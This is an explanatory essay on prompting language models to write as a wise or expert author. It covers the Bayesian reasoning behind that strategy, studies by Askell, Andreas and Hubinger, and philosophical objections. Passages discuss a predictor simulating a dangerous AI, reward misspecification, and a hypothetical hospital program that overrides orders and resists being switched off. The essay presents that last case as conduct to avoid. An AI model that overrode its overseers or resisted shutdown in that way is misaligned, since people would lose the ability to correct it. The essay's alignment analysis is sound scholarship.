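# Prompting Language Models to Write as a Wise or Expert Author: An Alignment Strategy and Its Objections

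## How a base model predicts an author

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed getting good output from such a model by prompting it to write as a wise or expert author. A user supplies a description of the author, or the kind of opening that author would write, and the model continues the text. The proposal is attractive because nobody would first have to give the model good goals of its own. It relies on a connection between predicting a text and estimating who wrote it.

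### Base models and assistants

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a passage, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model learns the probabilities from a corpus, a very large collection of books, news articles, code and forum posts. Developers show it the beginnings of documents and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to what came next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use "base model" for a model that has had only this phase of training.

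Base models have no special tendency to be helpful. If a prompt consists of a question, an answer is one likely continuation, but so is another question, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers add a tendency to be helpful in post-training, by training the model further on demonstrations, ratings or rewards until it replies in dialogue the way they prefer. This produces the kind of assistant the public uses. Prompting alone can achieve part of this effect. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues hold that a post-trained assistant is still roughly a character that the model predicts.

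### The arithmetic of authorship

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this about rutabagas, and the corpus presumably contains few statements of it, but a plausible continuation still depends on what else someone with that belief would be likely to think. The opening therefore helps predict the rest of the text by providing evidence about its author.

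Probability theory puts this in one line:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(author | prompt) × p(text | author, prompt)

The sum runs over all the authors who might have written the prompt. Each term is the probability that an author would continue with this text, multiplied by the probability that that author wrote the prompt.

Suppose that careful programmers wrote 20% of the files in a corpus and careless ones wrote 80%. At a certain point in a file, careful programmers write a safe line, such as one that checks its input, 90% of the time, and careless ones do so 30% of the time. Without other evidence, a good predictor gives the safe line a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Now suppose the prompt contains a clean opening, which careful programmers write 60% of the time and careless ones 10%. Files by careful programmers that open this way make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the corpus, and those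 by careless programmers make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so careful programmers wrote 12/20, or 60%, of the files with clean openings. The probability of a safe line therefore rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The weights keep changing as the model writes, because each new line becomes part of the text it conditions on. If the next line is safe, the careful share rises from 60% to about 82%. If it is unsafe, which has a probability of 34%, the share falls to about 18%, and further unsafe lines become likely. In Andreas's more general description of this process, a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and information about the speaker enters the text bit by bit and partly by chance.

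Literary theorists distinguish the real author of a text from the implied author, the writer that the text suggests, and both from the narrator. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. A model has only the text, so the authors in the formula are implied authors. For example, the implied author of a ghostwritten speech is the politician, even though someone else wrote it.

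The formula is also an identity. It holds for a perfect predictor of the corpus however that predictor works inside, so it does not show that a real network keeps anything like a list of authors. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this gap. It uses the same equation, with a hidden "concept" behind each document in place of the author, to explain why models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For an artificial type of corpus, it proves that a model which fits the corpus exactly will settle on the right concept as the examples accumulate. The proof requires that the examples carry more information about the concept than the unnatural format of the prompt takes away, and that the concept be among those that could have generated the corpus. Small networks trained on such a corpus learned from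 examples as the theory predicts, but only when the corpus had hidden concepts. Real corpora are far messier, so the result shows that training on prediction can produce this kind of inference, but not how much of it large models do.

### Evidence that models track author traits

Andreas claimed that the language models of 2022 sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

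Andreas's clearest evidence comes from a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and one third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who is not identified. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he fixed the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type articles 89% of the time. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, and so does the network across samples, but individual articles are mostly consistent because most authors' beliefs are.

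Andreas also reviews less tidy evidence from real text. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. It matched positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy, and setting it by hand changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people on the internet tend to get wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the difference is hard to explain except as a shift in who seemed to be answering. Still, 42% of the answers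 under the better prompt were wrong, and Andreas stresses that all these experiments show only narrow parts of an author's state, useful for specific tasks.

Later work has both supported and complicated this picture. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers in a corpus resemble one another enough for a model to treat them as a group, and reports that classifiers can predict from a model's internal states whether its coming answer will be truthful. It leaves open whether the group represents truth or the surface features that tend to accompany it. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested authorship by using a model's next-token probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. This method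 clearly outperformed asking models of similar size whether two texts share an author, and it improved steadily with model size.

That gap between a model's probabilities and its stated judgments reappears in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which examined six base models and their post-trained versions on German texts, some written by people and some by AI systems. Classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds well. The models' own answers about who wrote a text did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers less sensitive on average. This is a smaller problem for the strategy than it looks, since the strategy has a model continue a text, not judge who wrote it. The study also found that when the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI, the base models adjusted their odds by less than the stated share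 warranted, and most post-trained models adjusted by more. This is a bigger problem for the strategy, because it suggests that a plain statement about authorship may not change p(author | prompt) as the arithmetic requires.

Post-training may also narrow the range of authors a model writes as. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three post-trained OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation, prompting them to write as authors who differed in education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The most recent of the three, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote similar stories with recurring names such as Amara and Rachel whichever author he requested. All three models are old, and the comparison did not include a base model.

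### Buggy prompts and buggy code

If a clean opening raises the probability of good code, one that is not clean should lower it. In the programmer example, a careful programmer writes an opening that is not clean with probability 0.4, and a careless one does so with probability 0.9. Such an opening lowers the probability that the programmer is careful to 10%, and the probability of a safe next line from 42% to 36%.

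OpenAI found an effect in this direction in Codex, a GPT model that it had trained further on public code from GitHub. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained clean code. The bugs were ordinary ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, and the buggy code usually still ran. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) clarifies that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after either kind of prompt, but improved more after clean code. One would expect this if larger models are better both at programming and at recognizing signs of a careless programmer.

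Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts simply confuse the model. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and the model would have seen similar prompts. Later studies give the explanation more weight. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small code models on half-written functions. On one benchmark, the models solved 41.1% to 54.9% of problems at the first attempt when the given half had no potential bug, but only 0.5% to 3.1% when it had one. With no given half at all, they solved 3.9% to 9.3%. A change of author would not produce so large a drop, since careless programmers often write working code. The paper conjectures that the models overlook the small change and continue a common pattern, in which case they would not have updated on the bug at all, or that they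 cannot work around the bug because good code seldom contains such workarounds.

The problem has persisted in later models. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that on code prone to bugs, models are about as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared bugs with their later fixes and accounted for which of the two had been in the training data. The models produced the buggy version more often in every case, but the preference was strongest where they had seen only the bug, so memory of particular code evidently plays a part. The bugs in this study had also gone unnoticed in testing and perhaps in code review, which makes them poor evidence of a careless author. The coding results show that flaws in a prompt carry over into the continuation. They are weaker evidence that this happens because the model estimates the author, a claim better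 supported by the toy encyclopedia and the Professor Smith prompt.

### Simulators

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus generalized from such behavior in an essay called "Simulators". Alignment researchers had mostly thought about agents, systems that act to achieve a goal, but janus argued that a base model is not one. The essay compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern how people move and how rocks fall, whatever the people are trying to do. Janus likewise distinguishes the trained model, called the simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in its text, called simulacra. A character may have aims, but the model will just as readily generate the character's opponent or end the scene.

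From this, janus concludes that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the predictor's own power. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. It builds on an older thesis in alignment theory, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Nothing in principle stops an observer from predicting an agent with any such combination. Pre-training also gives a model no incentive to favor some authors over others. The model's output never becomes its later input during that phase, so the model isn't rewarded for steering the text toward what is easy to predict.

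Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) judge the thesis basically right in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It depends on training having produced a predictor, and it provides no method for finding the prompt that leads to a particular author. It also applies to malicious authors as much as wise ones, as the conspiracy-theory prompt illustrates on a small scale.

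### What a prompt can and cannot establish

A user who wants a wise author can condition the model only on text. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *observation conditional* for a condition on what appears in the data rather than on what is true in the world. They give the example of a model that predicts the pictures from a security camera. A user can condition this model on the camera showing a diamond in the vault, but not on the diamond being there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. For a language model, the process that collected the corpus corresponds to the camera.

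A prompt can therefore include the words "by a wise judge" without their being true. The effect of the words depends on who tends to write them. In the programmer example, suppose the prompt is the comment "written by a careful programmer". If careful and careless programmers add this comment equally often, the careful share stays at 20% and the probability of the safe line stays at 42%. If careless programmers add it more often, both figures fall. The clean opening made no claim about its author, but it raised both figures because careful programmers were six times as likely to write it.

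Better evidence can make the words a more reliable guide to the fact. The Codex researchers suggested labeling the training code by quality and then prompting the model with the "high quality" label. The label would be informative to the extent that the people or programs assigning it had checked the code. Hubinger and colleagues discuss adding web addresses and dates to the corpus for a similar purpose, but point out that these are also observations, which someone could fake or get wrong.

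### Aligned output

The Codex paper gives a definition that makes "aligned output" reasonably precise. A model is misaligned with its user's intent if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce what the user prefers and can tell which of the two the user wants. Inability alone does not count as misalignment, so aligned output is what the user would want out of what the model can write.

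This is a property of a text and the prompt that led to it. Having good goals is a stricter standard, because a model's goals would have to persist when the prompt changed. A programmer who cared about safety would write the safe line after either a clean or a sloppy opening, but the predictor in the programmer example, with the same parameters, writes it 66% of the time after a clean opening and 36% of the time after a sloppy one.

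## The proposal and the argument for it

A clean opening in a code prompt affects the code a model writes next, and the alignment proposal aims for a similar effect on the model's conduct. Its prompts point to an idealized persona, an author or character with a high degree of some virtue or skill. Researchers have developed two main versions, one using an AI assistant as the persona and the other using human experts.

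### Fourteen conversations with a good assistant

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked how far a prompt alone could take a base model toward being "helpful, honest, and harmless". Two members of the team wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate AI assistant. When the prompt contains these conversations followed by a new request, the model continues with the assistant's likely reply. The two researchers did not try to optimize the conversations, which they wrote before the team had any tests.

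A prompt of this length demonstrates a character rather than just naming one, which seems to matter. The online essay *alignment fine tuning is character writing* reports that a model did not play an invented character well when given a short description of her, but did when given the full text of a story about her.

The team tried the prompt on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For the main test they wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse response, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous group. A model passed if it gave the better response the higher score on

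log [ p(response | question) / p(response) ]

This measures how much the question raises the probability of the response. Dividing by p(response) keeps long responses from losing just because each added word lowers a text's probability. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised scores and made them improve faster with size. Harmlessness scores rose too, although none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The models had apparently filled in that part of the character from the corpus.

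However, picking the better of two responses is easier than writing a good one. The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because they made things up in conversation. On TruthfulQA, the prompt helped the largest models only slightly. A prompt made of TruthfulQA examples helped much more, so showing the models examples of the particular task was more effective than showing them a generally good character.

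The team also had the models complete 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Toxicity fell with the prompt, and after toxic openings it fell most in the larger models. But only the prompted models were also explicitly asked for a non-toxic completion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the assistant's character from the effect of that request.

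Contractors then talked to pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, in about 6,000 comparisons. When both models had the full prompt, the contractors preferred the largest model to one with 200 million parameters 84% of the time, which shows the effect of size rather than of the prompt. To test the prompt, the team cut it to one of its fourteen conversations. The contractors still chose the short version over the full one 47% of the time for the largest model and 44% for the next largest, so the other thirteen conversations added little that they noticed. The team did not test models without a prompt, because they would rarely have kept to the format of a dialogue.

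A last set of tests checked whether the prompt reduced the models' ability. On two sets of Python problems, it made small models perform worse and the two largest perform better. In these tests, the assistant's reply began by saying that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Nobody had tested anything, so this was a false statement by an assistant that is supposed to be honest. But programmers who write such a sentence may well write better code than those who don't, so the sentence is useful evidence about the author.

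### Context distillation

A 4,600-word prompt uses computing time and takes up part of the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Training the model further on the fourteen conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list as a prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that one has just appeared.

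They therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a new copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original gives with it. If C is the prompt, X the text that follows, p₀ the original model and p_θ the new one, training minimizes

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the target, and equals zero when they match. In the programmer example, let C be the clean opening. The original predictor gives the safe line a probability of 0.66 after C and 0.42 without it. When training begins, the loss on this line is 0.66 × ln(0.66/0.42) + 0.34 × ln(0.34/0.58), or about 0.12. It reaches zero when the new model gives the safe line a probability of 0.66 without C, so that it always writes as if it had just read a clean opening.

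The team ran the largest model with the prompt over a mixture of ordinary pre-training text and questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They recorded its fifty most probable tokens at each position and trained models of every size to match. On many tests the distilled models did about as well as prompted ones, though contractors slightly preferred the prompted ones. The team saw it as an advantage of prompting that people can easily read a prompt. Distillation loses this advantage because it puts the persona in the parameters, where a user can no longer inspect or edit it.

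### Why prompting was only a baseline

Askell and colleagues regarded prompting as a useful baseline but did not expect it to produce fully aligned behavior. They suspected that a prompt could only get a model to blend things that people in the corpus already do. They also had a concern about honesty that applies to any strategy based on an ideal author. An honest assistant must be right about its own abilities, and imitating a humble and honest expert does not ensure this. For example, a model that copies a human assistant's offer to book a flight makes a false claim about itself if it cannot book flights.

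The team also expected developers to train later systems with a mixture of methods, and thought that lessons about prompts might not carry over. Developers did move in this direction, and now rely on post-training to make models for the public helpful, honest and harmless, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes. Research on prompting has also continued. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) covers many methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as adding sample exchanges to the prompt or reminding the model to respond responsibly.

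### Predicting human experts

Hubinger and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of working out how people could safely get difficult work from a very capable predictive model, even if nobody can read off the information it has learned. They use "predictive model" to mean one with no goal beyond prediction. They propose having the model predict the most useful things humans could write. Their main example is research on AI alignment, which they think contains the hard parts of other demanding tasks and could help with later AI systems.

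In this version, the prompt selects the author's circumstances as well as the author. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor has to model the world around a writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A user could supply evidence that a researcher has started a project and ask for the results a year later. A more modest prompt would have the model predict a single researcher who is well rested and in a good mood. Researchers get much more done on their best days than on their worst, so predicting a long run of good days could be very helpful for designing experiments, criticizing arguments and writing code.

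People often prompt a language model with a label such as "AI:" and let it continue, roughly as in the fourteen conversations. Hubinger and colleagues consider this highly unsafe for a powerful predictor, because the model would be predicting an AI system that might itself be unsafe. They expect text by humans, even very unusual humans, to be fairly safe.

Predicting a human author makes the model less honest, however, because it will say yes if a user asks whether it is human. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having it predict a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers so that they claim to come from an AI. They worry that such odd setups could make the model more likely to predict an AI author.

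The method also has a ceiling, which should be what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. That is still more than imitation offers, because a model trained to imitate particular people isn't trained to surpass them, whereas a predictor can estimate what people would write in circumstances that never occurred. Hubinger and colleagues hope to reach this kind of "slightly superhuman" ability, above what people normally produce on a given task but within what some conceivable group could. They hope that the first AI systems able to transform society will fall below the ceiling, and that people can use those systems to help align stronger ones.

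### The case for calling it the safest known method

Hubinger and colleagues call careful conditioning the safest known way to draw such ability out of a language model. The main alternative is to turn the model into an agent that plans to achieve a goal, and developers then have to get that goal right. A model that predicts humans can also produce plans, but they are the plans those humans would make. The paper also argues that training is more likely to produce a true predictor than an agent with the intended goals.

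Another argument concerns unknown risks. Hubinger and colleagues think people can reason about prediction more easily than about the values that a complicated system of rewards would produce. They liken prediction to concrete in a choice of bridge materials. If a record-breaking bridge is sturdier in steel than in concrete in a simulation, but the simulation models steel less accurately, an engineer might reasonably choose concrete. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that other approaches would turn out to have problems similar to those of prediction if anyone examined them as closely.

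Their conclusion comes with four caveats:

- Some problems could be fatal. Besides predicting dangerous AI systems, the model might make predictions that bring themselves about, as when a forecast that a stock will fall leads its owners to sell. It might also conclude that its data come from a simulation that someone else controls, which they think no prompt can fix.
- Nobody knows which kinds of post-training leave a model that is still a predictor.
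- The method stops working above the human ceiling.
- One careless user can undo the precautions with a bad prompt, so the people who have such a model must use it both carefully and quickly.

"Safest known" is therefore a judgment about how the method compares with others. Hubinger and colleagues made it in January 2023 without an experiment comparing the methods' safety.

### What makes the strategy attractive

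Both versions can start from a base model and avoid training it on rewards. A model trained on rewards may learn something other than what its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for images that people find beautiful. The model might learn to produce beautiful images, or images that suit the tastes of the particular person rating them. A prompted base model has no such reward to exploit, because ratings of its output don't change its parameters. But a user who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the output that looks best can reintroduce some of the problem, because she is also selecting for what looks good to her.

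The training objective is also simple. For a model that already understands the world well, predicting the next token needs little further specification. An objective such as satisfying human preferences needs much more, because it requires a definition of what counts as a preference. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this simplicity makes training less likely to produce a model that behaves well during training but has some other, simpler goal.

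The corpus also contains much moral knowledge, in books, legal documents and forum discussions about how people should treat one another. Developers would find it very hard to write all of this down as rules. The results on harmlessness suggest that a prompt can get models to use this knowledge, since the models made better choices about harmful requests without seeing an example of a refusal. But the corpus also contains cruelty and bad advice, so the benefit depends on whether the prompt gets the model to write like the right authors.

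### Six premises

The full argument for the strategy depends on six premises:

1. What the idealized author would write is what we should want.
2. A prompt can select that author.
3. The model predicts how such a person really writes.
4. The corpus supports output good enough for the task.
5. The predicted author is human.
6. The system really is a predictor.

All six have to hold for the same text. If each held for 90% of texts and the failures were independent, all six would hold for only 53%.

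Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her basement wall. She describes it to a base model, then adds the opening lines of a report by a careful structural engineer. Even if the model predicts the engineer perfectly, a careful engineer would have visited the house, so the most likely report includes measurements, and the model will invent them. The homeowner needs a sound judgment based on what she knows, with a clear statement of what information is missing. If premise 1 is false in this way, better prediction will not help, because the model is predicting a different report from the one she needs.

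Premise 2 fails if the opening lines do not point to a careful engineer. Companies that sell wall repairs may write reports that begin the same way, and the model would then probably recommend an expensive repair. The homeowner could try a more distinctive opening, but she would need to know what careful engineers write that other people don't.

Even if the prompt makes clear that the author is a careful engineer, the model may have learned about careful engineers mostly from people who are not engineers. It would then write the report that a novelist or an advertiser would imagine a careful engineer writing. Premise 3 would fail, and the homeowner would have trouble noticing because the report would sound right. A paper whose title announces a full solution to the alignment problem raises the same difficulty, since such a paper is unlikely to contain one.

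Premise 4 is about ability. Engineers have written a lot about cracked walls, so the corpus may well be enough for this report. It is less likely to be enough for alignment research, where nobody has yet written the answer. If the premise is false, the model may predict the right author faithfully and still produce work too weak to use.

The reasons for trusting a careful engineer depend on the engineer being a person with certain training and motives. If the most likely author of the report is an AI system, premise 5 is false, those reasons no longer apply, and the report would have whatever faults that system has. The version with fourteen conversations does without premise 5, because its persona is an AI. Its supporters have to rely instead on the fact that people invented the character and made it a good one.

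Premises 2 to 5 depend on premise 6, because they describe which author a predictor would predict, and how well. If training has instead produced a system that chooses words for their effect on the reader, that system would use a prompt about a careful engineer to infer what the homeowner wants to read. It might still write an excellent report, but the evidence about the author would no longer give her a reason to expect one.

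## What "wise", "careful" and "expert" ask the model to predict

Premise 1 (that people should want what the idealized author would write) can fail even if the model predicts perfectly, as it did for the homeowner with the cracked wall. Whether it fails depends partly on what kind of author the prompt describes.

### Four kinds of author

A prompt can name a real person, such as a particular surgeon with many publications. In that case there is a fact about what she would write, and someone could in principle check the model's prediction by asking her. But a perfect prediction would also reproduce the mistakes she makes because of blind spots or on bad days.

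"An experienced surgeon" describes a type of person, and people of that type disagree. If 70% of experienced surgeons would advise operating on a certain patient and the rest would advise waiting, 70% of a perfect predictor's samples would recommend operating. Each sample reads like one surgeon's opinion, so a patient who sees only one sample won't learn that surgeons disagree.

A composite author combines many people's judgments, which can cancel out individual errors, but the result depends on how one combines them. Suppose three surgeons agree to operate if and only if a tumor is growing and the patient is strong enough. The first believes both conditions hold, the second believes only that the tumor is growing, and the third believes only that the patient is strong enough. Majorities then hold that the tumor is growing, that the patient is strong enough, and that they should not operate,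 which contradicts their rule. A real committee would have to resolve that contradiction before writing its report, so a prompt for a committee's report differs from a prompt for the majority view on each point.

No perfectly wise surgeon has ever written anything, so it is unclear what a perfect prediction of such a surgeon's writing would be. Any text in the corpus attributed to such an author comes from someone less than perfect, perhaps a novelist inventing a sage.

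Premise 1 is most plausible for the ideal author, who has no faults to copy, but predicting what an author would write makes most sense when that author is a named person. Hubinger and colleagues' well-rested researcher is a compromise, since real people are sometimes at their best. Curzer (2023) would probably approve of staying close to real people, because he objects to building ethics on characters that people can at best approximate and considers such ideals harmful as goals.

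### Skill, care and aims

Suppose a manufacturer wants to keep selling a solvent that harms the workers who use it, and hires a toxicologist to write a safety review. She knows the field well, checks every figure, cites every study correctly and admits uncertainty. But she chooses which studies to include so that readers will conclude the solvent is safe. A prompt for an expert and careful author fits her as well as it fits an honest reviewer, so a perfect predictor given that prompt would sometimes write her review.

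She knows from her expertise which studies matter, and her care keeps errors out of her writing, but neither determines what she wants the review to achieve. A wise author, in the ordinary sense of the word, would have good aims and good judgment about how to pursue them. She might know no toxicology, though, and she would then honestly say so and recommend someone who does, but the workers would still need a safety review.

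Some philosophers have held that anyone who really has one virtue has them all. Curzer rejects this doctrine, the reciprocity of the virtues, as another idealization. If he is right, signs of care in a prompt are evidence of good aims only to the extent that care and good aims are correlated among writers.

Making the toxicologist perfectly skilled and careful would not rule out a desire to mislead workers either. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) describes what philosophers who follow David Hume consider an ideal agent. This agent knows every means to its ends, has general and coherent desires, and has the self-control to act on them. People can meet all these conditions and still want very different things.

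### Defining the right answer by an ideal person

Several philosophers have defined right action in terms of an idealized person. If such a definition were correct, and a prompt described that person, premise 1 would be true by definition.

In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, the reactions of an ideal observer settle moral questions. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine everything vividly, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Limiting the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts keeps the theory from defining right action in terms of someone who already knows what is right, which would be circular. A definition of "wise" can be circular in the same way. If a wise author is by definition one who gives the right advice, premise 1 is true but useless, since a user would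 have to know the right advice to recognize a wise text.

The demand for vivid imagination raises another problem. Parents may have to decide whether their deaf child should have surgery that might let her hear. An ideal observer should know both what it is like to grow up among deaf people without ever having heard a sound and what it is like to hear. But someone who remembers sounds no longer knows the first life as a person living it does. The observer could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but the comparison would then depend on how one life looks when remembered after another.

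Smith's theory requires less, because his ideal person needs full knowledge only of means to ends. But he accepts Bernard Williams's point that people can be criticized for lacking a desire they would have if they vividly imagined its object, so some of the problem remains. A user with a question like the parents' may do better to sample several authors who have lived different lives than to ask for one who has understood all those lives.

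Wise people might also disagree even after all their reflection. Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that ideal reasoners would come to want the same basic things, but by the 2024 paper he thinks that argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best consequences overall, and Shcanlon believes in duties that rest on principles people can justify to one another. We could tell which of them began from bad premises only if we already knew what is desirable, which is what their reasoning was supposed to establish. A perfect predictor of "a wise philosopher" would write as Shinger in some samples and Shcanlon in others.

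Smith's replacement argument starts from a conception of agency in which an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. It would be less reliable if acting on its present reasons could damage its ability to act on its later ones, or if other agents could obstruct it. He concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. This would exclude the toxicologist, who interferes with what workers know about their own safety. But Smith defers the argument that this conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if it is, two wise authors could give different weights to helping and not interfering.

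### Copying the ideal person or taking their advice

Smith also distinguishes an ideal person as an exemplar, whom others should copy, from an ideal person as an advisor. He imagines a man whose only desires are to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, so the ideal version of him eats the apple. The real man can resist the chocolate only by causing himself pain.

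Suppose the apple gives 10 units of pleasure, the chocolate gives 7, and resisting the chocolate takes away 5. The ideal man feels no temptation, so he would choose the apple. The real man would get only 5 units from the apple after resisting the chocolate, so the ideal man would advise him to eat the chocolate. Smith concludes that people have reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do, which may differ from what their ideal selves would do themselves.

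If the prompt is the opening of an engineer's report, the model writes the exemplar's text, including measurements from a visit that never took place. To get an advisor's text, the homeowner could write the engineer a letter explaining that nobody can visit this week, and have the model write the reply. A careful engineer would say what she can't tell from a description and which signs would make the crack urgent. Framing the prompt as a letter solves the homeowner's problem with premise 1. Unlike Smith's advisor, who knows everything relevant about the man with the chocolate, the engineer knows only what is in the letter.

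### Acts that a perfect person never needs

Virtue ethics puts moral character at the center of ethics, where other theories put duties or consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue ethicist would recommend helping someone in need because doing so is charitable or benevolent. Rosalind Hursthouse defined a right act as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Her definition, which Robert Johnson objected to in 2003, makes the virtuous person an exemplar.

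In *Virtues for the Imperfect*, Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018) explain the objection that some acts are right only because the person doing them has a fault. Johnson's example is a habitual liar who writes down her lies to help herself stop. She seems to be acting rightly, but a fully virtuous person has no lies to write down. Similarly, Ulysses was right to have himself tied to the mast, although a person with perfect self-control would not need the ropes. Conversely, a virtuous squash player shakes hands with his opponent after losing, but a player who can't control his temper shouldn't.

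Defenders of virtue ethics have offered several replies:

- Russell (2008), in *That “Ought” Does Not Imply “Right”*, argues that the liar ought to keep her list but that "right" is a higher term of praise. Nieswandt and Hlobil answer that Johnson wanted an account of acts that people have good reason to do, and that a stricter use of the word "right" doesn't provide one.
- Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, would define right acts by the virtuous person's reasons. A liar and an honest person can both care about honesty, even though only one needs a list. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, objects with the television series *Dexter*, in which a police detective and her stepbrother both care about justice and a safer city. She pursues murderers, and he murders criminals who have escaped punishment. Reasons broad enough for the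 liar to share with an honest person may permit far too much.
- McAleer suggests defining wrong acts as what a fully vicious person would do. Such a person would not try to improve, so failing to improve is wrong. Nieswandt and Hlobil doubt that anyone could be fully vicious, because nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same thing. Someone with only some vices will often do the right thing.

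Nieswandt and Hlobil's own solution is to read the definition as being about someone who is virtuous now. The right act is what she would do if she came to be in the liar's circumstances, where she might no longer be virtuous. A virtuous person is disposed to correct herself if she ever becomes a liar, though she may never need to. Keeping the list is right because that disposition would lead her to do it.

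The objection becomes more serious when a machine acts on a human's text. Suppose a program manages a hospital's drug supplies by having a model continue the log of a wise and experienced pharmacist. One night the log records a manager's order that looks dangerous. The pharmacist might well override it. She knows the ward, will have to explain her decision in the morning, and would affect only one hospital if she were wrong. But if 5,000 hospitals run copies of the program, one misjudgment about such orders can affect all of them on the same night, so the program, like the angry squash player, should not do what the better character would do.

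Then suppose the manager tries to switch the program off. A wise human has good reason to resist someone who is about to kill her, but a program that copied her resistance would prevent people from correcting its mistakes. The program should instead let itself be stopped, wait for approval of unusual orders, and keep a record of decisions it was unsure about. As with the liar's list, the pharmacist needs these precautions much less than the program does.

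On Nieswandt and Hlobil's reading, one would ask what the pharmacist is disposed to do if she becomes a program with thousands of copies. Few people have settled dispositions about becoming a program, which is a larger change than becoming a liar. Asking for her advice is more promising. The prompt could describe the program and have her write rules for it, much as Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a good character for an AI system. But her rules would be only as good as the description, and the program's developers may not know its weaknesses. Someone must also ensure that the program follows the rules, because the next prompt could easily lead the model to predict the pharmacist's own conduct again.

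### A goal defined by long reflection

Ten years before the essay "Simulators", Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposed an alignment target defined by what a person would conclude. It aimed to give an AI system a precise goal without listing what is valuable. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term, which Christiano takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

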